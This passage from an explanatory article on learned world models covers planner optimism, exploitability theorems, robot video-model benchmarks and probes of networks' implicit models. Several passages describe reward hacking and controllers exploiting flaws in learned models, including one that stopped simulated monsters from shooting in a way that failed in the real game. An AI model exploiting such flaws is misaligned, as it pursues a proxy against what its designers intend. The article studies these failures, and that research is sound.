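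One remedy is to give the important parts of the image more weight in training. Zhao and colleagues did this for objects and the places where the gripper touches them, and trained the models to follow points on an object's surface from one image to the next. They also trained the models on new examples, which seem to have helped more. For one model, Cosmos3 Nano, the new examples alone reduced the error about objects by 25 per cent, and adding the other changes brought the reduction to 28 per cent.

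A more radical remedy is to stop asking the model to predict everything. Let v(s) be the total reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards. According to the *value equivalence principle*, a model p̂ is as good for planning as the true transition model p if it predicts the rewards correctly and

Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state, action and value function v that matters for the task. The sums cover all the possible next states s′.

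Suppose a push sends the cup to the left edge of the table, worth 4, half the time and to the right edge, worth 6, the other half. A model that always predicts the middle of the table, worth 5, gives the push the correct value, even though the cup never stops there. MuZero, a 2020 program that learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari games, used a model of this general kind, which predicted rewards, values and good moves without reconstructing the board or screen.

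Like a person's construal of a task, a model like this may leave out what the next goal requires. If the middle of the table becomes worth 10 and the edges 0, the planner will predict a reward of 10 from the push but receive 0. Wang and colleagues add that a model trained only to predict reward may not distinguish two situations that lead to the same reward but differ in something that matters for safety.

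### Choosing the best plan creates optimism

A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that plan's value, even if the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose it compares ten plans that are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimate of each contains independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.54 on average. With 1,000 plans it will be about 3.24, even though the chosen plan is still worth 0.

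If every plan is worth the same, the only harm is that the chosen plan turns out worse than predicted. But suppose there is also a familiar plan that is worth 1 and that the model estimates perfectly. The planner should choose it, but there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of the ten worthless plans will have a higher estimate. The planner tends to choose unfamiliar plans because the model's estimates of them are the least accurate.

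*Model exploitation* can arise even from unbiased noise. A planner chooses a plan because the model overrates it, and can do so without detecting the error. Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem when they trained a controller inside a learned version of a game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The controller found movements that stopped the monsters from shooting in the model but did not work in the real game.

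### Models that reverse the order of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition. Let J(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in reality and Ĵ(π) the average total that it earns in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In other words, π is really better, but the model makes π′ look better. If a person believes that a loose rug is as safe as bare floor, their model is exploitable. It ranks the direct route across the rug above the detour, even though the detour is slightly better.

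It might seem possible to build a model that is merely vague. Such a model would treat some policies as equal when they aren't, but would never rank a worse one above a better one. The paper proves that this is impossible under fairly general conditions. It assumes that

- there are finitely many states, all reachable, and at least two actions but finitely many
- later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and the rewards themselves are the same in the model and in reality
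- the agent can choose its actions at random, and its options include some policy together with every policy that differs from it only slightly.

Under these conditions, a model either ranks the policies exactly as reality does or puts at least one pair in the wrong order. The only exception is when all the policies are worth the same, either in the model or in reality.

The proof uses small changes to an agent's policy. If some small change improves the policy in reality but makes it worse in the model, then a step in that direction and a step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If no such change exists for any policy, then the same small changes are improvements in both the model and reality, so the model must rank policies correctly. The same proof covers *reward hacking*, where the transition model is right but the reward is a flawed substitute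 for what the designers want.

The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, so considering only good policies does not help. It doesn't cover an agent that chooses from a short, fixed list of policies, and the paper leaves open when such an agent would be safe.

However, the theorem doesn't say how large the reversal is or whether a planner would ever come across it. A model that reverses two policies worth 7.001 and 7.002 is exploitable in this sense but harmless. The paper therefore also defines a weaker standard, which ignores a reversal unless the two policies differ by more than some tolerance τ both in reality and in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as h is at most

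[(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)] / 2

where h and δ mean the same as in the simulation lemma. This number is the *safe horizon*. With a tolerance of 1 and a δ of 0.01, it is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps would require a δ of 0.0001, so the model would have to be a hundred times more accurate for the agent to look about nine times further ahead.

The formula is hard to apply to a learned model because δ is the model's worst error anywhere, including in states that its training data don't cover. If the model is completely wrong about a single action in a single state, δ is 1 and the guarantee shrinks to two steps. A planner may still do well over longer periods if it avoids that state, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do well.

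### When the gripper misses the fruit

Some of the clearest recent evidence about errors in learned models comes from video models for robots. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded real robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water, and opening and closing drawers. They gave video models the first image of each recording and the exact movements that followed, then compared the generated videos with the recordings. The recordings in which people controlled a robot or used their own hands last about two minutes each and contain several attempts at a task, about 40 per cent of which fail.

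In one example, the robot's gripper closes without catching the fruit, but the video shows it holding the fruit. In another, the robot closes every drawer, but the video, which follows the arm closely, shows a drawer left open.

Duan and colleagues found that every model, with every robot, was much better at predicting where the arm or hand would go than where the objects would go. Over the first 30 seconds with the AgiBot G2 robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The arm is easier to predict because the instructions largely determine its path, whereas the model has to infer what the object will do.

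The predictions also became worse over time, as these average scores for the same robot show:

| Model | Correct outcomes, first 30 seconds | Correct outcomes, whole recording | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
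| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Cosmos 3 came second over the first 30 seconds but last over the whole recording, so a short test can be a poor guide to a long rollout. The decline is consistent with compounding error, since the models build each part of a video on the parts they have already generated. GE-Sim 2.0 held up best, but its developers had trained it on an earlier robot from the same family, and its lead was much smaller on a different robot.

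Another AI model judged whether each outcome was correct. Duan and colleagues asked 119 people to compare pairs of videos, and the participants' choices agreed with the benchmark's various scores about 90 per cent of the time.

### Too many successes?

The outcome scores in WorldOracle don't distinguish between imagined successes and imagined failures, so they can't show that the models are optimistic. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested for optimism directly. They altered the movements in recordings of simulated robots completing a task, for example by making the robot loosen its grip or let go too early. They then ran the altered movements in the simulator to see which ones failed, and used a world model to estimate how likely each was to succeed.

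On one set of tasks, the model gave 79 per cent of the failures a value above 0.5, which Xu and colleagues counted as predicting success, but it gave only about 70 per cent of the successes such a value. The average values were almost identical, at 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for successes. On another set of tasks, the same model gave low values to nearly everything, including 99.7 per cent of the successes. The model overpredicted success on the first set and underpredicted it on the second, and its values did not distinguish good movements from bad ones on either.

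The usual explanation is that the models' training data contains few failures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing robot datasets as heavily biased towards success. *MiraBench* (2026) reports a case where a robot failed to lift a milk carton but a model showed a clean lift, and suggests that the model had learned to predict success.

Xu and colleagues explain how this could happen. Suppose that every time a gripper is above a cup in the training data, it makes the same good grasp and the cup rises. A model could then fit the data perfectly by predicting from the picture alone that the cup will rise, ignoring the grasp. This shows only that the wrong model would fit the data, not that training produces it.

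To test the explanation, Xu and colleagues trained the model further on altered movements, both failed and successful. The share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell from 80 per cent to between 30 and 43 per cent in four separate attempts. The same amount of further training on the original data made no difference.

The kind of failure also matters. In another comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures made by altering successful movements and another on 140 failures that a robot's policy produced on its own. The average gap in value between successes and failures was 0.124 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. A failure is probably more informative when the model can compare it with a success that started in the same way. But the test also favoured the first model, because it used the same kinds of alteration as that model's training data.

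Other findings suggest that a shortage of failures in the training data is only part of the problem. In the WorldOracle tests with the AgiBot robot, the models got many outcomes wrong even though about 20 per cent of their training data showed failed or clumsy attempts. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the models often left an object in place when the gripper should have pushed it over, which is not the error we would expect from a model that predicts success. Before further training, Cosmos3 Nano's error about objects was nearly as large in scenes without a failure (8.67) as in scenes with one (9.44).

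Zhao and colleagues also found that adding examples in which the gripper closes without securing the object reduced the error in such scenes by 18 per cent. Examples of successful holding worked better for training a model to predict that an object stays in the gripper. However, a third model, DreamDojo, predicted the motion of objects about 20 per cent less accurately after training on the new examples.

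### Distrusting the model

If a planner tends to favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts poorly, one solution is to identify where the model's predictions are unreliable. Engineers often train an *ensemble*, a group of models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. The models usually agree where data are plentiful but disagree where data are scarce, because each extrapolates differently. Their disagreement therefore serves as a warning that the predictions may be wrong.

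An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its models share. If every recorded grasp succeeded, all the models may predict that the next one will succeed too.

Many systems subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the models disagree. If the planner in the example with ten worthless plans subtracts 2 from its estimate of each unfamiliar plan, the chance that any of them will look better than the familiar plan falls from 82 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if one unfamiliar plan is really worth 3, the planner will overlook it about half the time.

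*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this caution is often unnecessary. In a simple example, an agent has records of one slot machine that pays out half the time and no records of a second. With a large enough penalty, the agent will always play the first machine, but without one it can try the second briefly and then keep playing whichever is better. It loses a little if the second machine is worse but gains for the rest of the game if it is better.

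Ni and colleagues then tested a method without penalties on standard datasets from simulated robots. It averaged 80.1 on 12 walking and running datasets, where 100 is roughly an expert's score. Adding a small penalty hardly changed the average, but the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4. Shrinking the ensemble from 100 models to 5 reduced the average to 65.9.

Results vary widely around these averages. On one dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Across all 33 datasets, the method did best when the recorded behaviour was poor or varied. It did worst when the data covered only a narrow range of decent behaviour, where it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. In mazes it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best rival that used a model. How much a penalty helps therefore depends on what the data leave out.

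### How far ahead to look

Because errors compound, engineers have usually kept rollouts short. But a short rollout leaves most of the future out, so the agent has to estimate the rest. After H steps, its estimate of the total reward is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^{H−1}r_H + γ^H Q

where the r's are the rewards predicted by the model and Q is a learned estimate of everything that comes later. The agent learns Q partly by choosing the actions that look best, so Q tends to be too high for the same reason that the best of ten noisy plans looks too good. If γ is 0.99, Q counts for 95 per cent of its full value after 5 steps but only 13 per cent after 200. A longer rollout relies more on the model and less on Q.

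Ni and colleagues therefore let each rollout continue until the ensemble disagreed more than it did anywhere in the training data. Rollouts often lasted between 64 and 512 steps, much longer than usual. When they lowered the cutoff to a level of disagreement that a tenth of the training data exceeded, the average score on the walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The agents had become far too optimistic about what would happen after a rollout stopped.

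Long rollouts worked partly because Ni and colleagues rescaled the numbers inside each model at every step, which limits how far a single prediction can move from the present state. The predicted state can then drift at most in proportion to the number of steps, instead of exponentially. Without the rescaling, the predicted states in one test grew out of control after about 10 steps.

The results show that short rollouts are dangerous without penalties, not that they are always worse. The best rival on the walking and running tasks, one of the cautious methods, averaged 83.6. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the finished agents in the real environment. This is common in the field, but someone with only a fixed dataset could not do it.

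### Repairing the model

Unlike penalties and short rollouts, training on failures changes the model itself, but a model that detects failures better may not make the robot more successful. After the further training by Xu and colleagues, the model misclassified 38 per cent of successes as failures, up from 31 per cent. In a different set of simulated household tasks, one version of the training reduced a robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17. A version with more varied examples was better at detecting failures, but the robot still opened the drawer only 25 times.

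A pessimistic model can also easily be mistaken for an accurate one. When Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered movements as failures, including those that had succeeded, the model became less optimistic, but it also gave real successes an average value of only 0.147. To tell whether a repair has worked, engineers have to look at successes as well as failures.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose using human judgements to correct the model. People can often see that a rollout is impossible even if they couldn't demonstrate the correct behaviour. An annotator compares two rollouts and picks the more realistic one, and training then makes the model assign that rollout a higher probability. The question has to be about realism, because an annotator asked which rollout is *better* may choose one that reaches the exit of a maze quickly by passing through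 a wall. Training on that choice would teach the model that passing through walls is possible.

To save effort, the method collects comparisons mostly for situations in which an ensemble of models disagrees. In mazes of 20 by 20 squares, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correct predictions from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent, while choosing situations at random raised it to 93.2 per cent. But a model trained from scratch on comparisons needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded steps.

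In these experiments, a program made the comparisons instead of people. It knew the true rules of each environment and never made a mistake. Bhamidipaty and colleagues would ask people only about gross violations, such as objects that vanish or pass through walls. For subtler errors, such as the path of a ball that flies off a pendulum, an annotator might prefer the wrong rollout.

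## How can one tell what model of the world a trained network has?

Researchers can study a network's implicit world model by looking for the state of the world in the network's internal activity, testing whether its outputs are consistent with one another, or teaching it something new and seeing how it generalises. They use these methods because they can't simply compare an implicit model with recordings, as they can with the video models for robots. The methods sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

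### Reading a board from a list of moves

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published an experiment with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. They trained a network on transcripts of games, each a list of at most 60 moves, to predict the next move. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but nearly all of its predicted moves were legal.

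To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used probes. At each layer, a network represents what it has processed so far as a list of numbers, often several hundred long. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of these numbers:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are numbers that measure the network's activity, and researchers choose the w's and b so that the sum matches something they already know, such as whether a square holds a disc. They fit the w's and b on some games and test them on others. If the sum is also accurate for the new games, the network's activity contains the information in a simple form.

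Li's team needed a more flexible probe to read the board well. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe was enough if discs were labelled by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. A probe can therefore fail just because researchers describe the state differently from how the network encodes it. Both groups also altered the network's activity so that the probe read a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match.

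### Physics inside video models

More recently, in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for physical concepts in video diffusion models, which make a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To get the model's internal activity for a real video, they ran this process backwards, from the video to noise. They then trained linear probes on this activity to tell videos of possible events from videos of impossible ones, such as an object changing shape while out of sight.

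Probes on the best diffusion model, WAN-1.3B, averaged 81.27 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Probes on V-JEPA 2 averaged 71.36 per cent, although its designers built it to learn useful representations by predicting hidden parts of videos. Probes on the compressed videos that the diffusion models take as input did no better than guessing, so the models' own processing must have made the information readable.

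Other probes recovered the starting position of a thrown ball almost perfectly and explained between 88 and 99 per cent of the variation in its starting velocity. Yet earlier studies found that video diffusion models fail at simple mechanics when a scene is unlike their training data. The models' internal activity seems to contain more information about physics than their videos show.

The ranking of models is less secure. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared several networks on two benchmarks, IntPhys2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP). They used linear probes, which received the average of a network's activity over the whole video, and *temporal* probes, small networks that received the activity from each part of the video separately. These are some of their results, as percentages:

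| Network | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, temporal | MVP, linear | MVP, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

Guessing would score about 17 per cent on IntPhys2, where a probe must rank both possible videos of a scene above both impossible ones, and 25 per cent on MVP, where it must classify both videos in a pair correctly. LTX-Video, the only diffusion model of the four, ranks first with linear probes and last with temporal ones. VideoMAE moves from last to first on IntPhys2 with the same change of probe, though that test had only 51 scenes and the scores varied a good deal between runs.

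The advantage that Esmati and colleagues found for diffusion models may depend on their use of linear probes. Averaging over a video can also hide information about the order of events, so *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) adds probes that preserve the separate parts of the video. But a more flexible probe can compute more of the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the network had already worked out the answer.

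### Readable but unused

A network may also contain information that it never uses. Suppose the network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner has two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂, and computes the steering from h₁ alone. If h₂ tracks the room's brightness, a probe will read the brightness from it perfectly. Setting h₂ to zero would make the probe fail but would not change how the robot steers.

A failed probe is not conclusive either, as the Othello colours showed. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) notes that linear probes measure what a fixed readout can decode, "not what a model uses or contains".

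To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to change its activity. Esmati and colleagues added noise to each of WAN's 30 blocks in turn while it generated videos. Their probes had worked best at block 22, but noise did the most damage in the first nine blocks. This shows that the part of a network that is easiest to read may not be the part that most affects its output. It doesn't prove that the information in block 22 is unused, because damage to an early block affects everything after it. The researchers also relied on their own probes to judge how plausible the damaged videos were.

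A more precise method is to change only what the probe reads, as the Othello researchers did. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies this method to VideoMAE, intervening on its internal representations instead of only analyzing them.

### Two routes to one street corner

Other tests need only a network's outputs. Suppose a network is trained on records of taxi rides and learns to give directions. Two taxis leave the same hotel for the same station. One drives a block east and then a block north, while the other drives a block north and then a block east, so they reach the same corner. The same routes are then open to both, because the streets ahead don't depend on how a taxi got there. A network with a coherent map must therefore allow the same directions after either start. If it allows "north, north, west" after one but not the other,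 it is treating one corner as two places.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode developed the mathematics behind this idea in the 1950s. For a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, their theorem implies that two histories lead to equivalent states exactly when the same continuations are possible after both.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the theorem into two tests. The *compression* test takes two routes to the same place and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two routes to different places and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are valid after one route but not the other.

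Checking whether a network's next step is legal isn't enough to tell what model of the world it has. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time without any information about the board. Two different boards may also allow the same next move, and the same hundred moves after that, before the difference between them affects which moves are legal.

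### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues tested networks that had learned turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections. One network learned from the shortest routes between places. Another learned from routes that would be shortest if the lengths of the streets were slightly different, and a third learned from random walks. The results, as percentages, were:

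| Test | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction (real differences found) | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8 | 3 | 100 |
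| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. At a detour, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places, but even rare detours caused nearly a third of its routes to fail.

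They also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. Even the map for the network trained on random walks needed streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct directions with random mistakes added at the network's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

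The compression and distinction tests may confuse unwise turns with illegal ones. Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability of at least 1 per cent, but a network trained on shortest routes may give a legal turn less than that because no sensible driver would take it there. This problem affects the two networks trained on efficient routes most. The detours don't depend on the threshold, so they are stronger evidence.

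The same tests gave a similar result for Othello. A network trained on championship games did badly, while one trained on artificial games did well, although the two had scored about equally on older tests. Expert games and efficient routes cover only a small part of what the rules allow, and a network can predict them without learning what happens outside them.

### An opponent that tries to cause illegal moves

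A tester can also search for the histories that a network handles worst. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) does this for chess. It calls a network *sound* if the network never chooses an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves, so one illegal move after such a sequence proves the network unsound.

The researchers trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training methods. Those trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time on new games. Each network then played 1,000 games against an opponent that always made legal moves but tried to make the network reply with an illegal one. For each of its possible moves, the opponent looked up the probability of the network's most likely illegal reply, then played the move for which that probability was highest.

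None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on random games made an illegal move in at least 97 per cent of games. The network trained to predict moves from 16 million human games failed in about 39 per cent of games that started with familiar openings, but in 86 per cent after 60 random legal moves. It had seemed reliable partly because its own moves kept the game close to positions like those in its training games.

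The strength of the opponent mattered a great deal. Choosing the moves to which the network assigned the lowest probability, as in the harder kind of detour that Vafa and colleagues used, worked about as well as choosing moves at random. A tester who tried only this method would have thought some of the networks far more reliable than they were.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the chessboard from each network's last layer, then used an opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe. If the networks relied on the board that the probe read, this opponent should have caused many illegal moves, but it was usually less effective than one that moved at random. When the networks did make illegal moves, the probe was often right about the board. For the networks trained on the largest collections, fewer than 20 per cent of these moves would have been legal on the probe's board.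 In the other cases, the network made an illegal move even though the information needed to rule it out was readable in the network's activity.

This is good evidence that the last layer contains information about the board that the network doesn't use there. It is weaker evidence that the network never uses the board, because the network could compute its options from the board in a middle layer and not use the board after that.

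### Teaching the network something new

Soundness concerns the task a network has already learned. A scientist's model of the world also helps answer new questions, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train a network further on a small amount of new data and see how it generalises. This reveals the network's inductive bias, so they call the method an *inductive bias probe*. Unlike a linear probe, it doesn't read the network's internal activity.

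One example is a line of positions, which MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first pad and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. The network learns to predict the calls but never receives the frog's position. The state is the pad the frog is on, so "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both lead to pad 2, while "right, right" leads to pad 3.

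The researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few histories with the right labels, and ask it to label other histories. They repeat this with many sets of labels, starting from the original network each time. Suppose a network gives these answers:

| Calls | Pad | First labels | Second labels | Third labels | Fourth labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
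| stay, right, stay | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right, right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A network *respects states* if it gives the same answer to histories that lead to the same state. The two histories that lead to pad 2 get the same answer three times out of four, so the score is 0.75. A network *distinguishes states* if it doesn't keep giving the same answer to histories that lead to different states. The history that leads to pad 3 gets the same answer as the others 50 and 75 per cent of the time, or 62.5 per cent on average, so this score is 0.375. In symbols,

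respecting = P(m(x) = m(x′)), when x and x′ lead to the same state

distinguishing = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), when they lead to different states

where m(x) is the network's answer for history x after the new training. Both scores are necessary, because a network that always answered 0 would respect states perfectly but distinguish none. Even a perfect learner would get only 0.5 for distinguishing in this example, since two random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues report their results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

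Networks did well with two or three pads but worse as the number increased. In Othello, a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, scored 0.703 for respecting boards and 0.624 for distinguishing them. The same network scored 0.708 and 0.843 when it started the new tasks from random settings, without first learning to predict Othello moves. Learning to predict moves therefore had not made it generalise according to the board.

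Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the result was often wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the real board. These networks seem to keep just enough of the board for the task they learned, much as a person's mental model of a maze leaves out obstacles that don't affect the route.

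### Good orbits, nonsensical forces

The best-known result of the same study concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between two bodies that depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance between them, r:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Newton's law of gravitation covers cannonballs and tides as well as planets. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits would learn something like this law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions, and its predictions of the next positions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

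They then trained it further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same method recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as input.

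These strange formulas are easy to overinterpret, because a program that searches for formulas will return one even if the predictions follow no law. The network need not compute anything like a cosine of a cosine. The comparison with the other model was also uneven, because that model received the masses directly. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a star, so a planet's positions give very little information about its mass. No network could calculate the force accurately without the mass. This objection applies less to the broader test with many artificial tasks, in which the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and failed to do so for orbits in similar states.

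### How to get Newton instead of Kepler

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network failed because of specific choices in its design and training. They made three changes.

Liu and colleagues first examined how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as distant ones, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Using linear probes, Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned this only roughly. When they plotted the network's representation of a circular orbit, the points formed four separate clouds instead of a circle. They replaced the symbols with continuous coordinates.

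With continuous coordinates, small errors compound when a network predicts a whole orbit from its own earlier predictions, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With this change, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than symbols did.

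Even so, the network still didn't learn Newtonian forces well. The change that mattered most was to shorten the *context*, the number of past positions the network can use. Over a short time Δt, Newton's laws imply approximately that

next position = 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

Suppose a planet orbits a star at (0, 0), in units where its acceleration towards the star is 1/r². Its next position can be calculated from only its current and previous positions. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step ago, with Δt = 0.2. If it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.2² = 0.04 units towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true orbit to three decimal places.

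When the context contained two positions, linear probes of the network's activity explained about 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force and about 90 per cent of the variation in the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse. When the context contained 100 positions, they explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the force and about 99.8 per cent of the variation in the dimensions of the ellipse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network with a short context calculates forces, as Newton did, while the network with a long context fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, as Kepler did.

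The network with the long context also predicted orbits more accurately, because noise in a few positions has less effect on a curve fitted through 100 positions. Training for accurate prediction therefore does not favor Newton's method in a network that can use Kepler's.

### What this changes

The new result doesn't overturn the measurements made by Vafa and colleagues, but it limits what can be inferred from them. The measurements showed that one network, trained in one way, didn't generalise according to Newton's laws. They didn't show that transformers can't learn to represent forces, and Vafa had not claimed this. He told MIT the question was "have they done it so far?"

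A network that doesn't learn Newton's laws may still learn an orderly model of orbits. Vafa and colleagues concluded that their network had pieced together rules that worked for particular tasks, but a network that fits ellipses has a single model that is correct for every orbit in its training data. It would presumably mispredict the orbit if a second star passed by, because the orbit would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents forces to cope better with such unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

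Their evidence for Newton's method is also incomplete. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the next, current and previous positions, divided by Δt². A network that has received two positions and accurately predicted the next may therefore contain nearly everything a linear probe needs to read the acceleration, even if it never calculates a force. The probes could also read the strength of the force, which this argument doesn't explain because the strength is not a weighted sum of positions. But Liu and colleagues did not alter the force represented inside the network or train the network on new tasks, so they haven't shown that their network passes the test the original one failed.

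They also simplified the problem by using one planet and a star of constant mass, and by recording positions at a single time interval instead of two. The simpler setting avoids the problem of unknown masses, which may account for part of the difference between the studies.

### Local rules or partial models?

Some researchers think networks hold bundles of local rules. In 2024, a group that examined an Othello network concluded that it had learned "a bag of heuristics". One such rule might be that when a player takes a certain square, the disc beside it usually changes colour. With enough of these rules, a network could get most boards right without any general procedure for turning discs over. This would explain how a linear probe can read the board accurately from a network that still fails in unusual positions. The taxi network that got lost after detours and the chess networks that made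 illegal moves also fit this view.

Others think that networks hold partial world models, which are coherent but leave things out or cover only part of the world. The ellipse-fitting network is the clearest example. Other examples are the Othello networks that track legal moves but not the whole board, and the taxi network trained on random walks. The taxi network could tell different places apart, and it found valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half of its turns were detours. But it often failed to recognise that two routes led to the same place.

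A network could fail whether it had learned local rules or a partial model, so failures alone can't show which it has. Local rules should fail when they conflict or when an unusual case breaks one. A partial model should fail whenever the information it omits affects the answer, and in the same way across tasks. The five force formulas differ, which supports local rules, but only weakly because of how the researchers obtained them. The Othello results support a partial model, because changing one internal representation altered the network's predictions in the way a different board would.

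### Must a capable agent have a world model?

A third group argues from mathematics that agents capable of pursuing a wide range of goals must have a predictive model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem to this effect. It assumes that

- the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules don't change
- the agent observes the full state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random
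- the agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Anyone who can observe how the agent acts on different goals can then estimate the transition model. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate, the error is at most

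|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose an agent crosses the loose rug from the dark bedroom, where the probability of a fall is 0.2. An observer lets it choose between two goals for the next 100 crossings, to fall at most k times or to fall more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it chose. If k is 5, a competent agent will choose "more than 5", and if k is 40, it will choose "at most 40". It should switch when k is about 20. The observer can then infer that the agent acts as though the probability of a fall is about 20/100, without either of them having to state a probability.

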